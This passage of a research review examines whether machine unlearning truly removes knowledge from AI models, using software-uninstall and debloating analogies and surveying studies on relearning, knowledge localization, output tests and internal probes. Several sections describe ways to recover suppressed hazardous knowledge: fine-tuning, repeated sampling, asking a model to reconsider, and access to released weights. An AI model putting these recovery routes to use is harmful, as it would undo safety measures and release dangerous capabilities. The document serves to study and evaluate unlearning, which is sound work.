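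The original mkdir has 5,673 lines, of which 2,967 are needed. A tool called Chisel wrongly removed 67% of the needed lines (about 1,990) and kept 8% of the unneeded ones (about 220). The result has roughly 1,200 lines, 79% fewer than the original, while the correct version is only 48% smaller. Judging the tools by how much they removed would therefore favor the broken program.

Bilal and colleagues tested eight tools. They could not score one of them, RAZOR, because it works on finished programs whose code is hard to match with the original lines, so they examined its output by eye. The averages for the other seven, over the programs that each could process, were:

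| Tool | How it chooses what to cut | Unit | False removal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Test cases | Lines | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Test cases | Lines | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Test cases | Lines | 55% | 24% |
| Cov_A | Test cases and static analysis | Lines | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | Functions | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | Functions | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | Functions | 0% | 80% |

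The tools guided by test cases cut far too much. In the worst case, Blade removed 94% of the necessary code from the text editor sed. The researchers had kept sed's option for running a script, which can use almost any of sed's features, so nearly the whole program was needed. The tools based on static analysis rarely cut anything necessary, but they left most of the unneeded functions in place, and LMCAS left all of them in five of the programs. The two groups' percentages are not directly comparable, because a function may contain one line or hundreds.

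### Why the tests passed

A tool guided by test cases treats code as unnecessary if the tests still pass without it. The tests cover the function the user wants to keep, usually under normal conditions, so the tool can mistake code that handles abnormal conditions for unnecessary code. In mkdir, Cov removed the error message for when the operating system refuses to create a folder, for instance because the disk has a fault. A tester could simulate the fault, but Bilal and colleagues say that no existing test suite for debloating does this. In the sorting program, Blade removed the locks that stop parallel parts of the program from changing the same data at once. Without them, the program can pass its tests repeatedly and fail only when the timing is unlucky or the load is heavy.

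Sometimes the testing caused damage. The program rm deletes files, and part of its code makes it skip the entries for the current folder and its parent. Blade removed that part and ran the tests to see whether it mattered. The altered rm then deleted the folder of basic commands in the test environment, and Blade crashed.

Tests miss false retention because they check only the features to be kept, not the ones to be removed. Cov_A cut down the compression program gzip to only decompress files, but left some of the compression code behind. If someone tries to compress a file with this version, it deletes the original without producing a compressed one. Even a test that tried compression might count the missing output as a successful removal.

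A company's own tests can mislead as much as a researcher's. In *The Used, the Bloated, and the Vulnerable* (2021), Ponta, Fischer and colleagues tried three debloating tools on a commercial Java application from the software company SAP. Its libraries contained 2,725 classes (units of Java code), and the tools reported that it needed about 11 of them. All 446 of the application's tests passed with the rest removed. However, the application looked up one of the removed classes by name while running, which none of the tools had detected, and the developer confirmed that the application would break without it. When the researchers set one tool to keep that class, it found nearly 1,600 others that the class might need.

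### What the ground truth adds

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs. On the medium and complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a program that could complete a performance test. The researchers then wrote DIFFER, a tool that gives the original and debloated programs the same inputs and compares their outputs. The outputs should match for features the user wanted to keep and differ for those that should have been removed.

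DIFFER therefore checks for both kinds of error. Of the 90 debloated programs that completed the performance test, 25 crashed or gave errors. In 39 of the other 65, a feature the tool should have removed still worked. That left 26 sound results, about 13% of all attempts. Twenty of these came from tools with the easier job of removing library code the program could never call.

DIFFER still depends on someone choosing the right inputs, and it can show that a feature survives but not how much of its code does. The hand-made versions let Bilal and colleagues count the code itself, including code that no test had reached. They describe seven kinds of fault in the debloated programs, three of which earlier test-based studies had reported. Their results also weaken the case for blaming the failures on too few tests, since some of the missing code matters only when the machine itself malfunctions.

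The study covers only 11 programs with one chosen use each, and two people can agree closely and still make the same mistake. The work is also too slow to repeat for every program, and doing it makes the tool unnecessary. Still, this small set of known answers was enough to show that passing a test suite was not good evidence that these tools had cut the right code.

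## What does the software case predict about an unlearned model?

Software leftovers survive and return through known mechanisms, and each mechanism suggests something that might happen in an unlearned model. The table lists these predictions, each with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Software mechanism | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can pass the remover's own tests and keep the capability. | The uninstaller and the person checking its work use the same incomplete list. | Models that pass also match a reference model on tests that someone else designed. |
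| Whatever the capability shares with wanted abilities is hardest to remove. | Windows Installer keeps a library that another program may need. | Unlearning does the same damage however much the two share. |
| Later changes made for other reasons can bring the capability back. | Knight Capital reused an old flag, which started Power Peg. | Unrelated fine-tuning helps an unlearned model no more than a reference model. |
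| A partly cleaned model can be easier to restore than an untouched one. | ZoomOpener tried to download a new copy only when the Zoom app was missing or broken. | Attackers need at least as much effort after unlearning as before. |
| A fresh build leaves less behind, unless something beneath it carries the residue. | A clean installation of Windows removed Lenovo's software, but the firmware put it back. | Models built without the material relearn it as fast as unlearned ones. |

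Three of these predictions are only about what can happen, so a single example would confirm them. It would be more useful to measure how often it happens, and whether it happens more than in a reference model. For instance, fine-tuning on general instructions might raise any model's score on a biology quiz by training it to answer questions. Only a larger gain in the unlearned model than in the reference model would be evidence of residue.

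The prediction about partly cleaned models is the hardest to carry over from software, because an untouched model already has the capability and there seems to be nothing to restore. The comparison makes sense if the original model has other safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Unlearning is usually done by further fine-tuning, which might weaken those refusals while only suppressing the knowledge. An attacker could then need less work to recover the capability than before the unlearning.

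A freshly built model may still start from the old model's weights, learn from its answers, or train on data that contain the material that was meant to be removed.

Some early results fit the list. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that training unlearned models on unrelated instructions brought back answers they had stopped giving. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model was trained to keep its knowledge of biology in a removable part. After that part was removed, the model took 350 steps to relearn the subject, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU.

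### The cost of shared knowledge

Two papers give good reason to expect wanted and unwanted knowledge to overlap. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proves that gradient descent favors solutions in which memorized text relies on the same mechanisms as general language ability. *GRAIL* (2025) compares the weights that matter most for forgetting with those that matter most for retaining, and reports an overlap of up to 61% within one subject area. But neither shows that the overlap causes the damage done by attempts at unlearning.

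Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the overlap. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia and, for a share of the training steps, let biology articles change only a small reserved set of weights. That share ranged from 0% in one model to 100% in another. The larger the share, the further the model's representations of biology were from those of other subjects.

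They then unlearned biology from all six models and compared how much this damaged other subjects at the same level of forgetting. Under RMU and a version of gradient difference, the models with the least overlap had about a quarter of the damage that the ordinary model did. Under a method that pushes the weights away from their starting values, the ordinary model had only about 1.3 times as much damage as those models, and the error ranges overlapped. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, were damaged more than distant ones.

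The special training may have changed the models in other ways, and at 254 million weights they are tiny by current standards. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that sharing makes unlearning more damaging. Windows Installer avoids that damage because it can leave a shared library in place and delete the files around it.

### Where does a model keep a fact?

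A model has no list of parts, so researchers have to look for a fact by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its answer changes.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activity in some layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and looked for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German". In two models with 8 billion weights, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, so blocking the usual set may leave another that can still produce the answer.

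Where a model stores a fact can also depend on how the question is asked. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed two models through training and tested them on the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept one copy of each fact, learning to give the fact in one format should have made it available in every other format the model could already handle. In the smaller model, this prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases.

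In other models, Elhelo and colleagues found separate small groups of components for the same fact in different formats. In one test on countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy in its own format by 29% to 89%, and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts, by at most 8%. A developer who uses open questions both to make a model unlearn a fact and to test the result could therefore miss the components that answer multiple-choice questions. Leftover files differ in this respect, because a file on a disk has the same contents whichever program opens it.

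Some evidence suggests that storage is more localized. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B erased the model's recall of one person or thing but not of others. The effect varied across model families. But a neuron can control access to a fact without storing it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examines "knowledge neurons", which earlier researchers had identified as storing facts. It found mostly the same neurons for 20 different prompts, and switching off the top 20 for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons seem to direct information rather than store it. The Qwen neuron might also only control access, in which case turning it off would suppress the knowledge without removing it.

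Even a complete map of a model's knowledge would probably not look like a list of files. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent many things in overlapping patterns and can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. That figure is an average over the whole model, and nobody can read two bits of knowledge from a single weight.

### Does knowing the location help?

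Researchers can avoid the search by planting facts in weights they choose. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), using TOFU's facts about fictional authors. They trained two models on the forget set but let only a random tenth of certain vectors change, so they knew where the new facts had to be. They then applied four unlearning methods, restricting each first to that region and then to a different random region of the same size.

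Changing the right region gave no significant advantage in making the model forget the authors while keeping its other knowledge. Lee and colleagues could also reproduce the internal outputs of a model that had never trained on the forget set about as closely by changing only the wrong region as by changing the right one. On a disk, by contrast, emptying one folder does not delete a program in another.

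However, unlearning might cancel a fact's effect by changing other weights, leaving the fact in place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by planting the personal details of fictitious people in known weights. They used AUROC to measure how well an unlearning method's changes picked out those weights. In their smaller model, a variant of NPO called SimNPO suppressed e-mail addresses almost as well as a method that had been given the location. But SimNPO's changes scored 0.515, close to chance, while the informed method's scored 0.915.

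Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for the forgotten details. The informed method leaked the fewest e-mail addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on numeric details.

These results are compatible with Lee's. The location may matter little for a model's answers right after unlearning but more for what returns later. However, the informed method also used a different loss from SimNPO, so the location may not explain the whole difference. A better test would apply the same method to the right region and a wrong one, then run a relearning test on each.

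Knowing where a fact is stored may not tell a developer where to make the change. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 facts and identified the weights that held them with an AUROC of 0.981. But those weights were the better place to intervene for only 17 of the facts. For 35 of the 36, the better place was a small set of extra weights known as LoRA, even though many of the facts were stored elsewhere.

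There is still a case for trying to locate knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes changing the stage at which a model looks up a fact, because an attacker may find another way to extract a fact that the model has already retrieved. But the locations researchers find may soon be out of date. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), the parts of a model responsible for certain skills shift considerably as training changes the weights, while those that hold factual knowledge move less. This matters for safety because most experiments on locating knowledge use simple facts, while a dangerous capability also involves skills. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, points out that capabilities combine knowledge from several fields and are harder to isolate than facts.

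### Partial knowledge and facts the model can work out

Unlearning may only lower the probability that a model assigns to a fact. Software residue has no equivalent of this, because even when it is incomplete, like the fragments of deleted files that survive on a disk, each fragment is either there or not.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured a model's confidence in related facts as well as the forgotten one. No list of the model's stored facts was available, so they chose their questions from an outside database. A second AI model then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the forgotten one. In most comparisons, counting related facts made unlearning look at least 20% less effective.

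In one example, a model ended up with low confidence that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner. The rating model could infer the original fact from these two, though the inference is closer to a good guess than a deduction.

Sometimes the deduction is sound. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has unlearned that they are siblings can deduce this if it still knows they have the same parents.

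To prevent this, Wang and colleagues look for the chains of facts that lead to the target and remove at least one fact from each. Their method chooses the set $C$ with the lowest total confidence,

$$\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in the fact $t$. Suppose it is 0.9 sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.8 sure that he is Ginny's, and 0.9 and 0.7 sure of the same facts about their mother, Molly. The cheapest choice is to remove both facts about Ginny, at a cost of 1.5. The model can then no longer infer that she is Ron's sister, but it has also forgotten who her parents are.

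The trade-off was severe in Gemma4-31B. With NPO and a retain term, unlearning only the target facts scored 0.387 for breaking the supporting chains, where 1 means all are broken. Removing every supporting fact raised the score to 0.999, but the model gave its original answers to only about 20% of questions on neighbouring facts. With the selective method, it kept its original answers to 84% of those questions, but the score was only 0.583. Each target had about 30 chains, and the model may need only one intact chain to work out the fact.

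Uninstalled software can come back only if a copy survives or something can fetch one. A computer does not rebuild a deleted program from the programs that remain.

It is also debatable whether a fact the model can deduce counts as residue. A reference model that had read who Ron's and Ginny's parents were, but not that the two were siblings, could make the same deduction, so an unlearned model that does no better than the reference meets the definition of removal. Blocking the deduction too requires a larger forget set.

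### Is the comparison worth making?

One objection is that the software comparison adds nothing. Researchers found residue in unlearned models without thinking about uninstallers, and they already have explanations specific to neural networks. Yang and colleagues, for example, argue that unlearning creates neurons that suppress an answer but leaves those that support it largely intact. Yoon and colleagues already recommend checking whether fine-tuning restores forgotten material more easily than in a reference model. The comparison could also lead people to look for a removable part where there isn't one.

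The objection is right that the comparison explains little about how models work, but an analogy can be useful even when it fails. Elhelo and colleagues derived a prediction from the common description of a language model as a knowledge base. The prediction failed in about half of the cases, and from this they learned something about how models store facts.

The software cases can similarly suggest tests that a developer might otherwise skip. The Power Peg accident suggests repeating the checks on an unlearned model after every later update, even those unrelated to the forgotten material. The second ZoomOpener flaw is a reason to check whether unlearning has weakened a model's other safeguards. The debloating studies show the value of test cases with a known answer, which Boglioni and colleagues built for unlearning by planting data in chosen weights.

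The software case doesn't give the probability that a particular model has kept a capability. The best-known examples are not a random sample, and even a reliable failure rate for uninstallers would be weak evidence about unlearning, because the two processes work so differently.

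## If a model no longer gives the answer, has the knowledge gone?

The knowledge may still be in the model, because unlearning may only have suppressed it. *Compared to What?* (2026), which tests models whose internal state is known in advance, concludes that behaviour alone cannot distinguish suppression from removal. Output tests are still the most common check, because they need few resources and no access to the weights. They are more informative when the tester varies the question and compares the results with those of a reference model.

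### What the tests measure

In the simplest output test, the tester asks the model questions about the forget set and counts the right answers. For multiple-choice questions, the tester usually treats the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. For open questions, a common score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps in wording with a reference answer.

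Word overlap with a reference answer can mislead in both directions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "soccer" where the reference answer is "association football". The overlap is zero, so a test of forgetting would count this correct answer as successful forgetting. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error. The reference answers in TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, are full sentences, so a model can have high overlap by repeating the question and getting only the crucial name wrong. Both teams therefore use another AI model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

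Other tests measure the probability of the forgotten answer, even if the model would not choose it. TOFU compares the probability of the right answer with those of wrong alternatives, and calls the result the truth ratio. The tester calculates this ratio for every forget question in both the unlearned model and the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

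Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, count a model as having forgotten if the p-value is above 0.1. On Llama 3, NPO failed with 0.03 and their own method, UNLEARN, passed with 0.26. Gradient ascent again ruined the whole model and still failed, with a p-value of about 10⁻²², presumably because a ruined model does not resemble one that never learned the material. But a high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to find one.

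A membership test uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Models usually find text they were trained on more predictable than similar text they have not seen. The benchmark MUSE compares the test's AUROC on the unlearned model with its AUROC on a reference model. According to *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), a good result is close to zero, while a large positive or negative result means too much or too little unlearning. Too much unlearning is common. In *Compared to What?*, over-suppression of the answer probabilities was the only signal that flagged every unlearned model.

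### Three benchmarks and their corrections

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from three benchmarks published in 2024. TOFU has 20 questions about each of its fictitious authors. MUSE tests whether models can forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, using six criteria that include privacy and whether the method still works when requests are larger or repeated. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) surveyed that year's papers and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. It warned that developers could easily fit their methods to the fixed questions.

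TOFU and MUSE come with reference models, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used TOFU without its reference model and counted unlearning as successful if the model failed to reproduce the answers. WMDP has no reference model, so it measures whether performance has dropped.

Later work has mostly added to these benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) noted that TOFU tests models on the questions used in training, which may inflate the results. It added membership tests and several other measures. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, still used WMDP and MUSE.

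Other researchers tested material outside the forget set. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) found that seven common measures could show success on the forget set but no notable unlearning on closely related text, though a reference model might also have that knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that methods had almost the same accuracy on forget questions, although RMU resisted harder questioning much better than other methods. Tests of general knowledge also missed severe damage to the model's knowledge of harmless subjects close to the forgotten one.

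Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing: the original questions, altered versions that keep the same meaning, and deliberate attempts to recover the information. Most benchmarks use only the original questions.

### Slightly altered images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tested altered examples on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. They took a forgotten image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and made 100 copies, each with a little random noise that a person would not notice. Write $m$ for the unlearned model, $a$ for the reference model and $x'$ for an altered copy. The residual knowledge is then

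$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $\tau$ limits the size of the alteration. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of the copies and the reference model recognises 75, the ratio is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that traces of the image remain. A value below 1 means that the unlearned model does worse than one that never saw the image.

The researchers used three sets of photographs: a small set called CIFAR-5, with 200 training images in each of five categories; the full CIFAR-10; and ImageNet-100, with 1,300 images in each of 100 categories. In each set, they made the model unlearn half the images in one category. The reference model could still learn the category from the other half, and it recognised about 90% of the unaltered forgotten images in CIFAR-10.

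With alterations of size 0.013, 11% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-5 and 8.5% of those in CIFAR-10 had a ratio above 1. The CIFAR-5 result is the stronger evidence of residue because the unlearned model recognised about 90% of the altered copies overall, compared with 85% for the reference model, and nearly half the images had a ratio above 1 at the largest alteration. In CIFAR-10, the unlearned model did better than the reference model on some images, but it recognised only about 50% of the copies overall, compared with the reference model's 85%.

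Two reference models trained from different random starts would also disagree about some noisy images. Hsu and colleagues count the reference model's own ratio as exactly 1, so their percentages don't account for these chance differences.

They also prove that the two models must sometimes disagree under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition of approximate unlearning. For images with many pixels, the probability that the models disagree on an image or on a slightly altered copy is at least about $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$. This bound is about 2% when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$, and zero when $\delta=0$. The proof treats images as points on a sphere and assumes that the models agree on at most half of the sphere. It supports testing altered examples, but it doesn't show how much residue a real model has.

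### Other languages and multi-step questions

Hsu and colleagues leave the extension to text open, but the nearest equivalent is asking the same question in a different form. Lizzo and Heck did this with translations of TOFU. After unlearning the authors in English, Llama 3 passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. The script rather than the language seems to have made the difference. Bad translation probably doesn't explain the failure, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of 400 Hindi items.

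Lizzo and Heck interpret the failure as a sign that the information remained accessible. But failing the TOFU test shows only that a model's answers differ from the reference model's, and the difference could be in either direction. Their study also concentrated on one unlearning method. Rewording does not always expose a difference. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method whose answers stayed close to a retrained model's even on paraphrased questions about the data to be forgotten.

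A question can also approach a forgotten fact indirectly. Qian and colleagues combined facts into questions with six logical structures. In a chain question, for example, the model has to name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, which it can do by recalling that he was French and that France is in Europe. Other questions require it to rule out an alternative or reason backwards from a false conclusion. The researchers measured forgetting as

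$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% therefore gives 75%.

The experiments covered six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The task vector method measures how fine-tuning on the forget set changes the weights, then subtracts that change. On Llama, its forget quality was 59% for direct questions and 63.5% for chains, but only 27.6% for backward reasoning. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words had a forget quality of −44% on backward reasoning, meaning the model answered these questions better after unlearning than before.

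In eight of the 18 combinations of model and method, forgetting was better on chains than on direct questions. But in 17 of the 18, at least one of the six structures scored lower than the direct questions. Taking the worst of six scores makes this more likely, but the result can still depend heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

These scores compare each model with the same model before unlearning, not with a reference model. Someone who had never heard of Louis Joseph might guess from his name that he was European, and a reference model could do the same. A low score therefore shows that the model can still answer the question, but not that it still holds the fact it was meant to forget.

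### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether a model's first answer was its best one. They unlearned the WMDP biology material from Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B and asked each multiple-choice question. They then either asked the model to reconsider or, if its answer was wrong, told it so and removed that option. The table gives the accuracy for Llama.

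| Model | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Wrong option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67% | 66% | 83% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 41% | 76% |
| NPO | 25% | 48% | 70% |
| RMU | 27% | 27% | 54% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Random guessing reaches 50% in the last column because the score includes the 25% of answers that were right the first time, and guessing among the three remaining options gets a third of the rest right. After gradient ascent, the model got 68% of the rest right, about as good as the original model's first attempt at the whole test. The unlearned model's initial score of 25% therefore greatly understated what it could still do.

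Gradient ascent had also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 57% to 25%. It seems to have disrupted how the model chose a first answer to any question, rather than removing its knowledge of biology. RMU was much more selective. After RMU, the model still scored 55% on general knowledge, and neither follow-up recovered much of the biology.

The size of the effect depended on the model. When asked to reconsider, Zephyr improved only from 25% to 29% after gradient ascent, and hardly at all after NPO. Some of the recovered answers may have come from ordinary biology knowledge rather than the hazardous material.

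Pan and Wang also held a conversation with the model, correcting its mistakes, before asking the test question. This usually raised the unlearned models' accuracy by a few points, and by about ten at most. The original Llama also gained up to seven points, so part of the improvement probably had nothing to do with forgotten knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, a conversation about the forgotten biology lowered Llama's general knowledge score from 55% to 23%. An output test with a fresh conversation for each question would miss this damage.

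### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks make the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so an unlikely answer appears occasionally. If the forgotten answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

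Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure called leak@k. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and take the expected value of the highest score among $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right].$$

They estimated it by generating 200 answers to every question and averaging over the possible groups of $k$ answers. The following results are for TOFU on a version of Llama with about a billion weights, with answers drawn from the model's full range of possible answers. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set.

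| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The reference model had never seen the forget set, but its score still rose to 0.622 with 128 attempts, so most of NPO's 0.745 is not evidence of remaining knowledge. The gap between the two models is evidence, and it grew from 0.037 with one attempt to 0.123 with 128. BLUR-NPO scored below the reference model throughout.

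An example from MUSE shows how a model can produce a fact it never learned. A news article reported that bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel would be renumbered 669. The reference model had not trained on the article, but the most revealing of its 64 answers also gave 669, which it could have guessed because 666 has few likely replacements.

RULE's score of 0.041 is excellent if the aim is to keep the answers from users. It is puzzling as evidence of removal, because a model never trained on text about these authors would guess right far more often. RULE seems to have trained the model to avoid the answers.

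On WMDP, the RMU model's score rose with more samples, but random guessing among four options would also include the right answer 90% of the time after eight attempts. The NPO model's score stayed at 26% however many times the researchers asked. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they removed the options, it wrote gibberish. A stable score near chance can therefore come from a model that no longer answers properly.

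### Are output tests enough for a hosted model?

A provider can make a model's outputs pass tests like these while leaving its internal state intact. How much that matters depends on who can access the model. Many people use AI only through a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights on its own computers and can monitor what users ask.

Yoon and colleagues discuss the view that it is enough for the model not to answer, because the danger comes from users obtaining the information and a service can reliably withhold it. They accept this view when the only aim is to control outputs, but not when someone has asked for the influence of their data to be removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) still recommends output measures for detecting leaks through the interface, but not as the only sign that unlearning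 has worked.

This view is reasonable for a hosted service, but it changes the standard from matching a reference model to keeping the total number of harmful answers low. A user who wants dangerous instructions does not care whether a reference model could have guessed them, and an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts will appear about 100 times in a million. By this standard, RULE's low score is an advantage, even though it is far from the reference model's score.

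The tests also have to cover the ways people actually ask questions. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that unlearning methods struggled even when users could see only a model's answers and asked simple questions in various formats, with no specialised attack. Xu and colleagues point out that information can also persist outside the model, in search databases, caches and the stored memory of AI agents, so a test of the model alone might miss a document that a hosted service can still look up.

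Output tests also apply only to the weights the tester checked. Providers often fine-tune their models, and even unrelated training can bring back forgotten answers, so they would have to repeat the tests each time. If customers can fine-tune the model themselves, the provider would have to test each customer's version or restrict what customers can train it on.

Releasing a model's weights removes the protection that hosting provides. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can only send questions to a hosted model from those who can download the weights and train them further. Attackers with the weights can work unmonitored for as long as they like, and the provider cannot take the weights back. Theft would have the same effect, so the protection also depends on the provider's security.

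*Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) recommends that developers whose methods work only through an interface say whether they are claiming suppression, access control or removal. A provider that has tested only outputs could reasonably claim that the current version of its service withholds certain information under the tested conditions.

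## Can measurements inside the model find what remains?

Internal measurements can detect knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers, but a negative result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Each measurement detects a particular kind of trace in a particular part of the model, and knowledge can remain in another form or elsewhere.

Measuring a model's internal activity is like searching the disk for leftover files after uninstalling a program, rather than checking whether the program still opens. The activity is harder to read than a leftover file, though, because it is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have to choose a method for interpreting those numbers, and their choice affects what they find.

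### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still represents where people were born. They run it on sentences about many people, record the numbers one layer produces, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict each person's birth city from those numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe scores each city with a weighted sum of the numbers and picks the city with the highest score. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and found that deeper layers separated categories better.

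A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model called ELMo. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. The difference between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a probe with low selectivity may have used irrelevant features.

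Tests of unlearning need another control, because a probe may also work on a model that never learned the material. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget whole categories. They then trained a linear probe on the features that feed the final layer, using labelled images from every category, including the forgotten one. These are the results for one forgotten category in CIFAR-10:

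| Model | Model's accuracy on the category | Probe's accuracy on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on random labels | 0% | 92% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 75% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 67% |
| Reference model | 0% | 77% |

Only 15 points of the 92% after random-label training are evidence that features survived, because a probe also reached 77% on the reference model, which had never seen the category. The features that model had learned from other images were good enough to pick out the new category once the probe had labelled examples. Measured against the reference model, the other two methods left no residue. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the reference model (85%) than on the model that had learned the category (75%).

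Gao and colleagues found firmer evidence of suppression in another experiment, where they applied the random-label method to only the final layer and left the earlier layers unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten category still fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other categories stayed at 93%. A classifier can therefore pass the usual output test without any change to its features.

The proposed remedy ties the final layer to the average features of each category, so that unlearning can't simply turn that layer away from the forgotten category. On CIFAR-10, this brought the probe's accuracy below the reference model's for three of the five methods tested. However, the unlearned models themselves still recognised between 13% and 81% of the forgotten images.

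### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no trained probe, because it reuses the model's own last step. A language model normally turns its final representation into a score for every token, using a matrix $W_U$, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does this with the representation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

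Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" is likely at layer 20 and very unlikely at the output, the layers in between have lowered its probability, as one would expect from suppression.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes the lens as an approximation. Early layers often produce unrelated words. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest in the middle layers, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Finding the forgotten answer with the lens is therefore more informative than failing to find it.

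### Comparing representations

Researchers can also compare a whole layer before and after unlearning, without looking for a particular fact. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) did this with questions in several languages and found that unlearning mainly changed the late layers, leaving the early and middle ones largely intact.

A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' representations of the same inputs, with one row per input and the average subtracted. Then

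$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

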